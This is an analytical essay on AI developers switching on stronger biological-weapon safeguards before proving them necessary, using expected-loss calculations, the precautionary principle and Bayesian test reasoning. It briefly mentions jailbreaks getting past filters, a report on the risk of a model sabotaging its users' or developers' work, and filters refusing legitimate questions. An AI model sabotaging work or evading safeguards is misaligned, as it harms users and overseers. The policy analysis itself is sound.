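# Precautionary activation of AI safeguards: sound risk management or failed evaluation science?

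## What precautionary activation means and what is in dispute

Precautionary activation is the practice of switching on stronger safeguards for an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer has determined that the model is dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this in May 2025, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did it in July. Both companies feared that a model might help someone without specialist training to make a biological weapon. Their tests could no longer rule out this ability, but did not confirm it either. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) listed Google DeepMind as a third leading developer that had acted on such grounds.

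AI safeguards are measures against misuse of a model, such as filters that block dangerous answers, and against theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Theft matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The dispute over precautionary activation starts from what the companies had promised about when these safeguards would apply.

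### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links levels of dangerous ability to safeguards. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). By late 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced a framework, and many of the measures in these documents are voluntary. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it added risk reports, which are periodic public assessments of the catastrophic risk from its models.

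The core of a framework is an if-then commitment. In the general form given by Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer must if necessary delay release or further development until they are. In the worked example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the weights where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment. The sceptics expect it to require little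 more than running tests.

The X in such a commitment is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was in force when the company first acted, requires the company to upgrade its safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, because the model would meaningfully increase risk under the existing ones. A developer therefore needs a test to determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

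Nobody can run the most direct test of a model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. The Carnegie Endowment describes this test as an idealised experiment in which researchers recruit determined, reasonably talented people with no deep expertise, give them basic equipment and moderate amounts of time and money, and instruct them to make and release a particular weapon. Some of them also get the AI model, and a control group gets everything else. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

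Researchers can approximate this experiment without the weapon. Volunteers can attempt the hardest laboratory steps on a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. An expert can play a future model over chat, so that researchers learn where beginners get stuck and can turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. But laboratory work with volunteers is expensive and slow, and in 2024 most developers used much simpler tests, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

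### Why the early tests could only clear a model

The early tests were rule-out tests. They consisted of questions that are easier to answer than it is to guide a beginner through making a weapon. A model that could give that guidance could surely answer the questions, so when a model fails, the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. A pass removes that argument for safety but does not show that the model is above the threshold, much as passing a written driving test does not show that someone can drive.

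Even when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, the conclusion that it is safe needs further support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which arguments for a model's safety often rely: that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will notice precursors before a dangerous ability arrives. A model may do badly because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools. The Carnegie Endowment proposes a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, and a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest the dangerous ability is near, before it is clearly present. The design therefore included some margin of caution well before any developer invoked it.

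Rule-out tests were useful for as long as models failed them. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that models scored mostly below human experts on publicly described biology tests in early 2023 and clearly above them on most of those tests two years later. A test that nearly all current models pass is saturated, which means it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Ho and Berg regarded a low score on such tests as good evidence that a model adds little risk, and a high score as "highly ambiguous".

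*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* illustrates the ambiguity with models that score among the top one per cent of entrants in the Biology Olympiad. Some people infer that such a model could soon teach terrorists to make a deadly flu, and others reply that the tests measure only regurgitation. Anthropic later called this condition a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't use those results to argue strongly that the risk is high either. For that it would need rule-in evidence, which is strong enough to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

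The evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that within a year developers would no longer be able to argue that a model is safe because it is incapable of harm. They would instead have to argue that its safeguards prevent harm, which requires testing the safeguards. Rule-out tests are still in use, however. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, on the successor to the first model the company released under stronger safeguards, has a section of "rule-out evaluations" for the next threshold.

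### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. The relevant threshold is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CBRN-3 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (such as undergraduate science degrees) to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same threshold as significant help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Neither wording quantifies how much help is significant, but read literally, the "or" sets a lower bar because help with a single stage would be enough.

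Anthropic activated the safeguards without claiming that Opus 4 had reached this level. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", but said it was close enough to the line that the company could not exclude the risk. He also said that, on the company's modelling, a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

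After releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the older ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic planned to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the safeguards in use. Testing of that model, Claude Opus 4, then gave it a further reason. Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor on some tasks that stood in for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers (specialists who probe a model for dangerous behaviour) found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Testing also informed at least the choice of safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, which Anthropic concluded did not need ASL-3 and released under ASL-2. A sceptic might still object that Anthropic cannot cite its tests as the cause of a decision it had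 already made about Opus 4.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic used classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of content. At first they blocked only content on biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded, after further evaluation, that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

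On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for users. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires strong safeguards before release. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the threshold as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. A longer OpenAI definition, which the technology site BGR quoted, refers to giving "novice actors with basic relevant training" enough meaningful assistance to enable them to create biological or chemical threats. The safeguards included refusing suspect prompts and flagging potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

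OpenAI reasoned from a trend. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had forecast that upcoming models would reach High. Earlier models were already "on the cusp", and the company believed that a series of improvements, each of which looked minor in isolation, could carry a model across. OpenAI needed the trend to justify acting because its phrase about evidence is weaker than Anthropic's. A developer that can no longer rule out a danger has lost an argument for safety, but any harmless product lacks definitive evidence of danger, so that lack gives no reason to act unless something else makes the danger plausible. The *GPT-5* system card nevertheless repeats OpenAI's phrase almost word for word for a more widely used model.

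### The defence and the charges

Defenders of precautionary activation argue that leaving out necessary safeguards is a much worse mistake than adding needless ones, because it could contribute to a catastrophe, while needless safeguards block some legitimate questions and use extra computing power. Boaz Barak of OpenAI conceded that nobody could say for sure whether ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also commends the High classification as a model for other developers.

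Critics reply that the practice makes capability thresholds unfalsifiable. If a developer activates safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, and every new model passes the easy tests, no likely result could show that the safeguards were unnecessary. A step-down rule would meet this objection by stating in advance what evidence would lead the developer to deactivate the safeguards, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify that evidence.

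They also object that developers decide when their own thresholds apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the final decision on Opus 4. As Perrigo pointed out, the company judges its own compliance and faces no external penalty for a breach beyond possible damage to its reputation. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* observes that OpenAI's agent performed much like an earlier model, o3, on the company's dangerous-capability tests, although OpenAI had placed o3 below High.

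The most far-reaching criticism is that developers now rely on judgement where they had promised measurement in their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found that risk thresholds are often implicit in the response a developer chooses, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. Anthropic conceded in 2026 that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

Some of the suspicion is about the phrase "as if". A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had, and whether the difference meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction makes no difference to users, since the same filters run in both cases. But it matters for any promise that applies only once a model actually reaches a level, because the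 developer can have the safeguards in place without yet having to keep the promise.

### Whether to act and how well to measure

Arguments about these cases often conflate whether it was right to switch the safeguards on with whether the measurement behind the decision was good enough. The decision should be judged by how likely the model is to be dangerous, how bad the harm would be, how much protection the safeguards give and what drawbacks they have. The quality of the measurement depends on how well the tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

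Ho and Berg examined the biological-risk testing of eight developers and concluded that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the tests were too limited to establish the danger but showed enough to make it plausible, and a plausible danger of that size can justify moderately burdensome safeguards. On this reasoning, the weakness of the tests is one of the reasons to act.

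Good measurement would not guarantee effective safeguards either. Even if a trial established large uplift beyond doubt, the developer might install filters that any determined user could bypass. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers, in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed and acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. Someone who thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were right to activate safeguards still has reason to ask whether those safeguards work.

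Poor measurement also causes problems even when activation is justified. Safeguards on Claude don't make a rival's equally capable model any safer. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models reached a threshold, it would have evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. In 2026 Anthropic reported that this had largely not happened, and that its uncertainty "translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

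## Decision theory: when to act without proof

People often take precautions against dangers they cannot demonstrate. Most journeys end safely and most houses never burn, but people fasten seat belts and buy smoke alarms because these precautions take little money or effort and the loss could be terrible. Defenders of precautionary activation apply the same reasoning to AI models. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, makes the assumptions behind this reasoning explicit.

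### An expected-loss rule

Suppose a developer must decide whether to add safeguards to a model before releasing it. Let p be the probability that the model is above the capability threshold. Let L be society's expected yearly loss if the model is above the threshold and has no safeguards, counting only harm that attackers could not have done without the model. For example, a yearly chance of one in a thousand of an attack that costs $1 trillion gives an L of $1 billion. The safeguards prevent a share e of this loss and cost C each year in computing power, staff time and legitimate questions that go unanswered.

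If a model below the threshold does no serious harm, the expected loss without safeguards is pL. With safeguards, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L to the attacks that get through. Activation is the better choice when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − e)L from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives the rule:

activate when p > C/(eL).

In an illustrative case, safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent 80 per cent of the $1 billion loss expected if the model is dangerous. The developer should activate them once p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 50/800, or 6.25 per cent. A developer that puts this probability at 10 per cent should therefore act, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless.

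| Case | C per year | e | L per year | Activate if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $50 million | 0.8 | $1 billion | 6.25% |
| Safeguards that are easy to bypass | $50 million | 0.1 | $1 billion | 50% |
| Loss a hundred times smaller | $50 million | 0.8 | $10 million | 625% (never) |
| Much costlier safeguards | $2 billion | 0.8 | $1 billion | 250% (never) |

Safeguards can save at most eL a year, which is $800 million in the base case. If they cost more than that, they are not worth having even on a model known to be dangerous. This is why no probability of danger is high enough to justify them in the last two cases.

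The rule also shows that "we could not rule it out" is an incomplete reason. Nobody can rule out a probability of one in a million either, and in the base case that would be far too low to justify the cost. The developer needs to believe that p is above a threshold set by C, e and L.

Much of the dispute is therefore about L and C rather than the test results. Two experts can agree on everything a model did in testing and still differ a hundredfold on how many people would try to use it for an attack, which no biology test measures. In the example, that difference alone reverses the decision. The rule identifies where developers need judgement but doesn't reduce how much they need.

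The decision also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The company bears much of C itself, through computing bills and frustrated customers, while the public would suffer nearly all of L. A company that counted only the one per cent of the loss that fell on its own business would be in the third row of the table and would never activate the safeguards. Critics who object that developers decide when their own thresholds apply therefore have a point, even if developers act in good faith.

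### Waiting for a better test

Waiting for better evidence can be more expensive than acting now. Suppose that p is 10 per cent and that a perfect test would take six months. If the model is on the market without safeguards during that time, the expected loss that safeguards could have prevented is half of 0.1 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $40 million. Six months of safeguards cost $25 million. The developer should therefore switch them on while it runs the test.

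The test is still worth running. It has a 90 per cent chance of clearing the model, which would save the developer $50 million a year, so its expected value is $45 million a year. But the developer gains this only if it finishes the test and is willing to withdraw the safeguards if the model passes. The calculation that supports activation therefore also supports further testing and a step-down rule.

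Waiting for proof may take a long time. Anthropic wrote in its report on the ASL-3 safeguards that as models approach a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status", and it was still evaluating Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. It could instead have delayed the release until it knew the model's status, which would have avoided the risk but would also have lost whatever good the model did in the meantime.

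Waiting is more dangerous when the harm is irreversible. If a developer tests a model for six months and finds it dangerous, it can add filters that day and has lost only six months of protection. Filters added later cannot prevent misuse of stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without them. If a stolen copy stayed useful to attackers for five years, a theft during the test would expose the public to five years of harm. Adding safeguards early is reversible, since the developer can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

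How much this adds depends on how long a stolen model remains more dangerous than the models anyone can download. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). If they are right, the special case for early security is weaker than the five-year figure suggests. Similar public models would also lower e for the filters, because a determined attacker could use one of those instead.

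### How the defenders argue

Anthropic's public argument is mostly that erring towards caution has few drawbacks. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the Responsible Scaling Policy let the company "err on the side of caution" and apply a higher standard without being sure the model needed it. Several features of the safeguards were meant to keep C low. The experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would contribute to a weapon mainly through repeated exchanges over long projects, so the company did not aim to block single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also set up exemptions from some of the filters for organisations it had vetted.

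OpenAI put more weight on the stakes. In June 2025, a month before launching ChatGPT Agent, it wrote that it did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how much protection was enough. It conceded that its capability assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon and could not definitively predict real-world misuse.

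Boaz Barak, the OpenAI researcher who called an unprotected release "deeply irresponsible", also gave reasons to think that p and L are substantial. In posts reported in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He wrote that an unprotected ChatGPT Agent could narrow the knowledge gap and give advice closer to a subject expert's. He granted that models might have offered nothing beyond a web search in 2024, but said this was "definitely not true today". This argument is better than an appeal to the size of the catastrophe alone because it explains how the model would make the catastrophe more likely. However, it largely leaves out laboratory skill, which advice may not be enough to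 supply.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative commended the High classification. In its article *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran reported OpenAI's finding that a weapon would probably require weeks or months of questions, which gives the company time to notice a pattern and intervene. That is a reason to expect a high e. But she also asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and how quickly OpenAI could detect someone exploiting it. The answers affect e, and in the table a fall in e from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the required probability from 6.25 to 50 per cent.

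### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers have debated this kind of reasoning for decades as the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states the weak form, which holds that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong form calls for regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 comes closer to the strong form by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

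Sunstein accepted the weak form as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand unambiguous evidence of harm before acting. He objected that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including regulation and inaction, so applying the principle consistently would rule them all out. He argued that people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time and neglect both its probability and the side effects of preventing it. The objection applies readily to AI filters. Releasing a capable biology model without them might help a terrorist, but a filter that refuses a virologist's question might delay a vaccine.

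The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to rescue the principle from what he called the dilemma objection, that it is either trivial or incoherent. Some defenders had proposed a minimum standard of evidence below which a danger does not count. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replied that this fails whenever the side effects of a precaution meet the same standard. His own solution is proportionality, which he divided into two requirements:

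- **Consistency:** the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against that precaution. A version specifies how much evidence is needed, how bad the harm must be and what to do about it.
- **Efficiency:** among the precautions that pass the consistency requirement, people should prefer the less costly.

A version of the precautionary principle could require a safeguard whenever there is plausible evidence of mass casualties. This version supports filters on a model that might help someone start a pandemic. It would count against the filters only if there were plausible evidence that they too could cause mass casualties, which is hard to argue when the filters are narrow and exempt vetted laboratories. If the version covered any harm to health, however, the delayed vaccine would count and the filters would fail the consistency requirement. On Steel's account,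 then, the case for activation holds for catastrophic harms and narrow safeguards, and a developer cannot extend it to every refusal it wants to call precautionary.

Steel also discussed a proposal by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner for choosing when nothing is known about the probabilities. Gardiner would choose the option with the least bad worst case if the precaution is sure to avert the catastrophe, its drawbacks are very small, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. AI filters do not meet these conditions, since some attackers may get past them and their drawbacks are more than minimal. A developer therefore cannot avoid estimating p by calling it unknown.

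Precautionary activation is closer to the strong form of the precautionary principle than its defenders' modest language suggests. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards even when the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. That puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends this shift, partly because it makes firms research the risks of what they sell. Anthropic avoids the paralysis that Sunstein described because failing to meet the burden only means that the model goes on sale with filters.

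Sunstein thought that supporters of the weak form of the precautionary principle should mainly work on matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Anthropic did something similar in February 2026 with a different threshold, for models that can carry out AI research. It had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but found that ruling out the capability was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its users' or developers' work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. A report is much less burdensome than new controls, so a lower probability of harm is enough to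 justify it.

Steel's discussion of scientific evidence is relevant to the charge that developers have replaced measurement with judgement. According to the argument from inductive risk, a scientist who decides that the evidence for a claim is sufficient must judge how bad it would be to be wrong, so values enter even into careful measurement. Critics reply that this confuses accepting a claim with acting as if it were true. Under precautionary activation, the developer acts as if the model were dangerous without deciding whether it is. But someone still has to choose how probable the danger must be to justify acting, and even a perfect measurement of that probability would not determine the threshold.

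### Thin evidence and public policy

The same reasoning has more serious consequences when governments use it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks, because companies disclose selectively and researchers study what is easy to measure. A technology can also look safe until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches. The tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years.

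Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is itself a reason to regulate, but chiefly in ways that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process rules, which limit how they do it (like a requirement to print nutrition facts). Their argument supports a duty to investigate and disclose more directly than any particular filter.

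Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about acting on risks that nobody can measure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters can only use personal judgement to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, because there are no comparable past events to count and no reliable theory from which to calculate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median among forecasting specialists was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave figures near zero.

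A good track record does not show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below one per cent. With a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster is worse. They also warned of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should govern what we do. The expected-loss rule has this weakness, because as L grows without limit, C/(eL) falls towards zero and any suspicion justifies any cost.

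These arguments are weaker against precautionary activation than against the policies Narayanan and Kapoor were addressing. They were writing about extinction, whereas the biological thresholds also cover smaller attacks. They also allowed that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their main concern is legitimacy, since a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a number it cannot justify to them. That concern would apply if a government made ASL-3 compulsory. It applies less to a company that restricts its own product, although the company's users have no vote either.

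In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that precaution is sometimes warranted but held that it needs a stronger justification than action against demonstrated harm. They preferred resilience, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. These measures reduce L in the rule for every model, including those whose developers have no safeguards. But they take time and public money, and until they are in place a developer must decide based on the current L.

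The two sides agree about evidence more than their papers' titles suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, and Casper and colleagues want process rules to serve the same goal. They disagree about what to do while the uncertainty lasts. That disagreement has little practical effect when a safeguard's burden is low enough to justify it across most of the plausible range of p and L.

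### The objection that filters are too little

Other critics think the developers are not nearly cautious enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, has long warned that AI more capable than humans could cause human extinction. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of five developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series in which MIRI staff speak for themselves. They found that no framework stated how much risk the company would accept after all its safeguards were in place, or included a process for estimating probabilities.

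Collman and colleagues had several reasons to think the companies overconfident. The frameworks tend to treat test results as the upper limit of what a model can do, when they are only a lower limit. Protections against jailbreaks "tend to crumple within days or minutes" of a release. The frameworks also deal with dangers already identified, whereas mature industries allow for dangers they have missed. Collman and colleagues wanted developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the reliability of their safeguards and how often their tests miss a danger, and then either stop or explain why it is worth going on.

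Their objection shows a limit of the expected-loss rule, which compares release with safeguards only to release without them. The rule can therefore support activating safeguards on a model that should not be released at all. If B is the yearly benefit of having the model in use, release with safeguards is better than no release only when B > C + p(1 − e)L. Suppose that p is 10 per cent, e is 0.8 and L is $100 billion. The rule then strongly supports activation, since the safeguards prevent an expected $8 billion of harm a year for $50 million. But an expected loss of $2 billion a year remains, so release is justified only if the yearly benefit exceeds that loss plus the cost of the safeguards.

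Whether this is the actual position again depends on L. Collman and colleagues consider disasters on the scale of extinction very likely, and if they are right, few precautions short of stopping would be adequate. Someone concerned only about a biological attack could accept their demand for numbers without accepting their conclusion. That demand conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that expressing guesses as probabilities gives them false authority. A developer could largely address both concerns by publishing a range for each quantity, explaining the reasons for it, and showing whether the decision changes within it. When Google DeepMind wrote that it could not "rule out" a risk, Collman and colleagues asked whether it had a particular confidence level in mind. The same question applies to Anthropic's use of the phrase for Opus 4.

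### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Developers could answer such questions more easily if they first decided how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the capability behind it. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

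A risk threshold can require more than the expected-loss rule. In the base case with p at 10 per cent, the safeguards are well worth their cost and leave an expected loss of $20 million a year. If society had set the limit at $10 million a year, the developer would still have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. Capability thresholds cannot be used to check whether such a limit is met, because they omit how many people would attempt an attack and how many would get past the filters.

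Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds better in principle but capability thresholds more practical, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable and a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low ones. They recommended that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. Much of the argument about L would then take place before any particular product is waiting for release, whereas thresholds such as "significantly help" postpone it until the decision has to be made. In 2024 they found no company that appeared to have clear limits on the risk it would accept.

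They also held that regulators are the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk, because the public bears it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more sharply that AI technologists have seized the power to set risk tolerances, "going against long-established norms". Better tests would not resolve this objection, because even perfect knowledge of a model's abilities would not entitle its developer to choose the risk that other people run.

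A justified activation also does not show that the tests behind it were sound. In the base case, the developer should activate safeguards at any p above 6.25 per cent. This applies both to a developer that has run no biology tests and puts p at 10 per cent because recent models have improved quickly, and to one whose careful trial puts it at 90 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how far a test result should change p, and a saturated test hardly changes it.

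## Measurement theory: can a threshold still be shown not to be crossed?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The statement "We cannot rule out that this model is above the threshold" describes the developer's tests, not the model. It holds for any model that passes them, dangerous or harmless. The developer would have to retract it if the model failed a test that dangerous models reliably pass. The charge that precautionary activation is unfalsifiable is, more precisely, that a pass cannot contradict the statement and that failures are rare when nearly every current model passes every available test.

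Critics also use the word for thresholds defined too vaguely for any result to count as evidence either way, and for the policy of activating safeguards whenever doubt remains. A better test could settle whether a single model has crossed a threshold, but it would not fix a vague definition or oblige a developer to act on the result.

### How far a result should change the estimate

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is above the threshold. It runs a test that 95 per cent of models above the threshold pass, and so do 90 per cent of models below it. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be above the threshold, and 190 of those would pass. Of the 800 below it, 720 would pass. A model that passes is therefore one of 910, of which 190 are dangerous. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

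P(above, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

The pass raised the estimated probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 20 per cent to about 21 per cent. If only 10 per cent of models below the threshold could pass, a pass would have raised the estimate from 20 per cent to about 70 per cent, and a failure would have lowered it to about 1.4 per cent.

| Models below the threshold that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
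|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 11% |
| 81% | 23% | 6% |
| 10% | 70% | 1.4% |

In the base case of the expected-loss rule, the developer should activate safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds 6.25 per cent. The test in the first row cannot change the decision, because it leaves the estimate at 21 or 11 per cent, and both are above that threshold. The test in the last row can change it, because a model's failure on the test would justify leaving the safeguards off. A test becomes useless for this decision once about 81 per cent of harmless models pass it, even though almost a fifth still fail.

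Running additional saturated tests helps little. If a model passed ten tests like the first one, and the results were independent, the estimate would rise to only 30 per cent. In practice the results would not be independent, because a model that knows a lot of biology tends to pass all the tests.

These figures also assume that only 5 per cent of dangerous models fail. If poor prompting made 40 per cent of dangerous models fail the test in the last row, a failure would lower the estimate only to 10 per cent, and the developer should still activate the safeguards.

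Nobody knows the true error rates of any of the biology tests. Doctors can calibrate a diagnostic test on patients known to have the disease, but AI developers have no collection of models known to be above the biological threshold, so they have to argue for the error rates indirectly. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. One is that a harmless stand-in task tracks the dangerous one, which affects how many harmless models pass. Another is that testers have drawn out the model's full ability, which affects how many dangerous models fail. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well.

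### The reversed burden of proof

Anthropic's own policy, as quoted by Collman and colleagues, required the company to make "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". Medical researchers face a similar burden of proof in non-inferiority trials, which they use to show that a new drug that is cheaper or easier to take is not appreciably worse than the standard one. No trial can show that two drugs are exactly equal, so the researchers choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and try to rule out a larger loss.

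Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points. The researchers give each drug to 100 people, and the standard drug cures 80 per cent while the new one cures 79 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to 10 points better. Because the interval extends beyond the margin, the researchers cannot rule out that the new drug is unacceptably worse. The trial failed because it was small. With 1,000 people on each drug, the same cure rates would give an interval from about 4.5 points worse to 2.5 points better, and the new drug would succeed.

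"Could not rule out" is therefore a normal result in medicine. It is testable because researchers fix the margin, the outcome they will measure and the number of patients before they see any data. If the margin could be chosen afterwards, someone with a stake in the result could widen it until the drug passed or narrow it until the drug failed.

Safety frameworks specify much less than this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does set a baseline, comparing a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used the tools of 2023. But the threshold definitions don't specify how much help counts as "meaningful" (OpenAI) or "significant" (Anthropic), which test to use, or how large the sample should be. The companies publish many of their tests and cut-offs in system cards, alongside the results, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the tests and cut-offs were chosen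 before the results were known. Anthropic keeps some of its cut-offs secret because it considers them sensitive.

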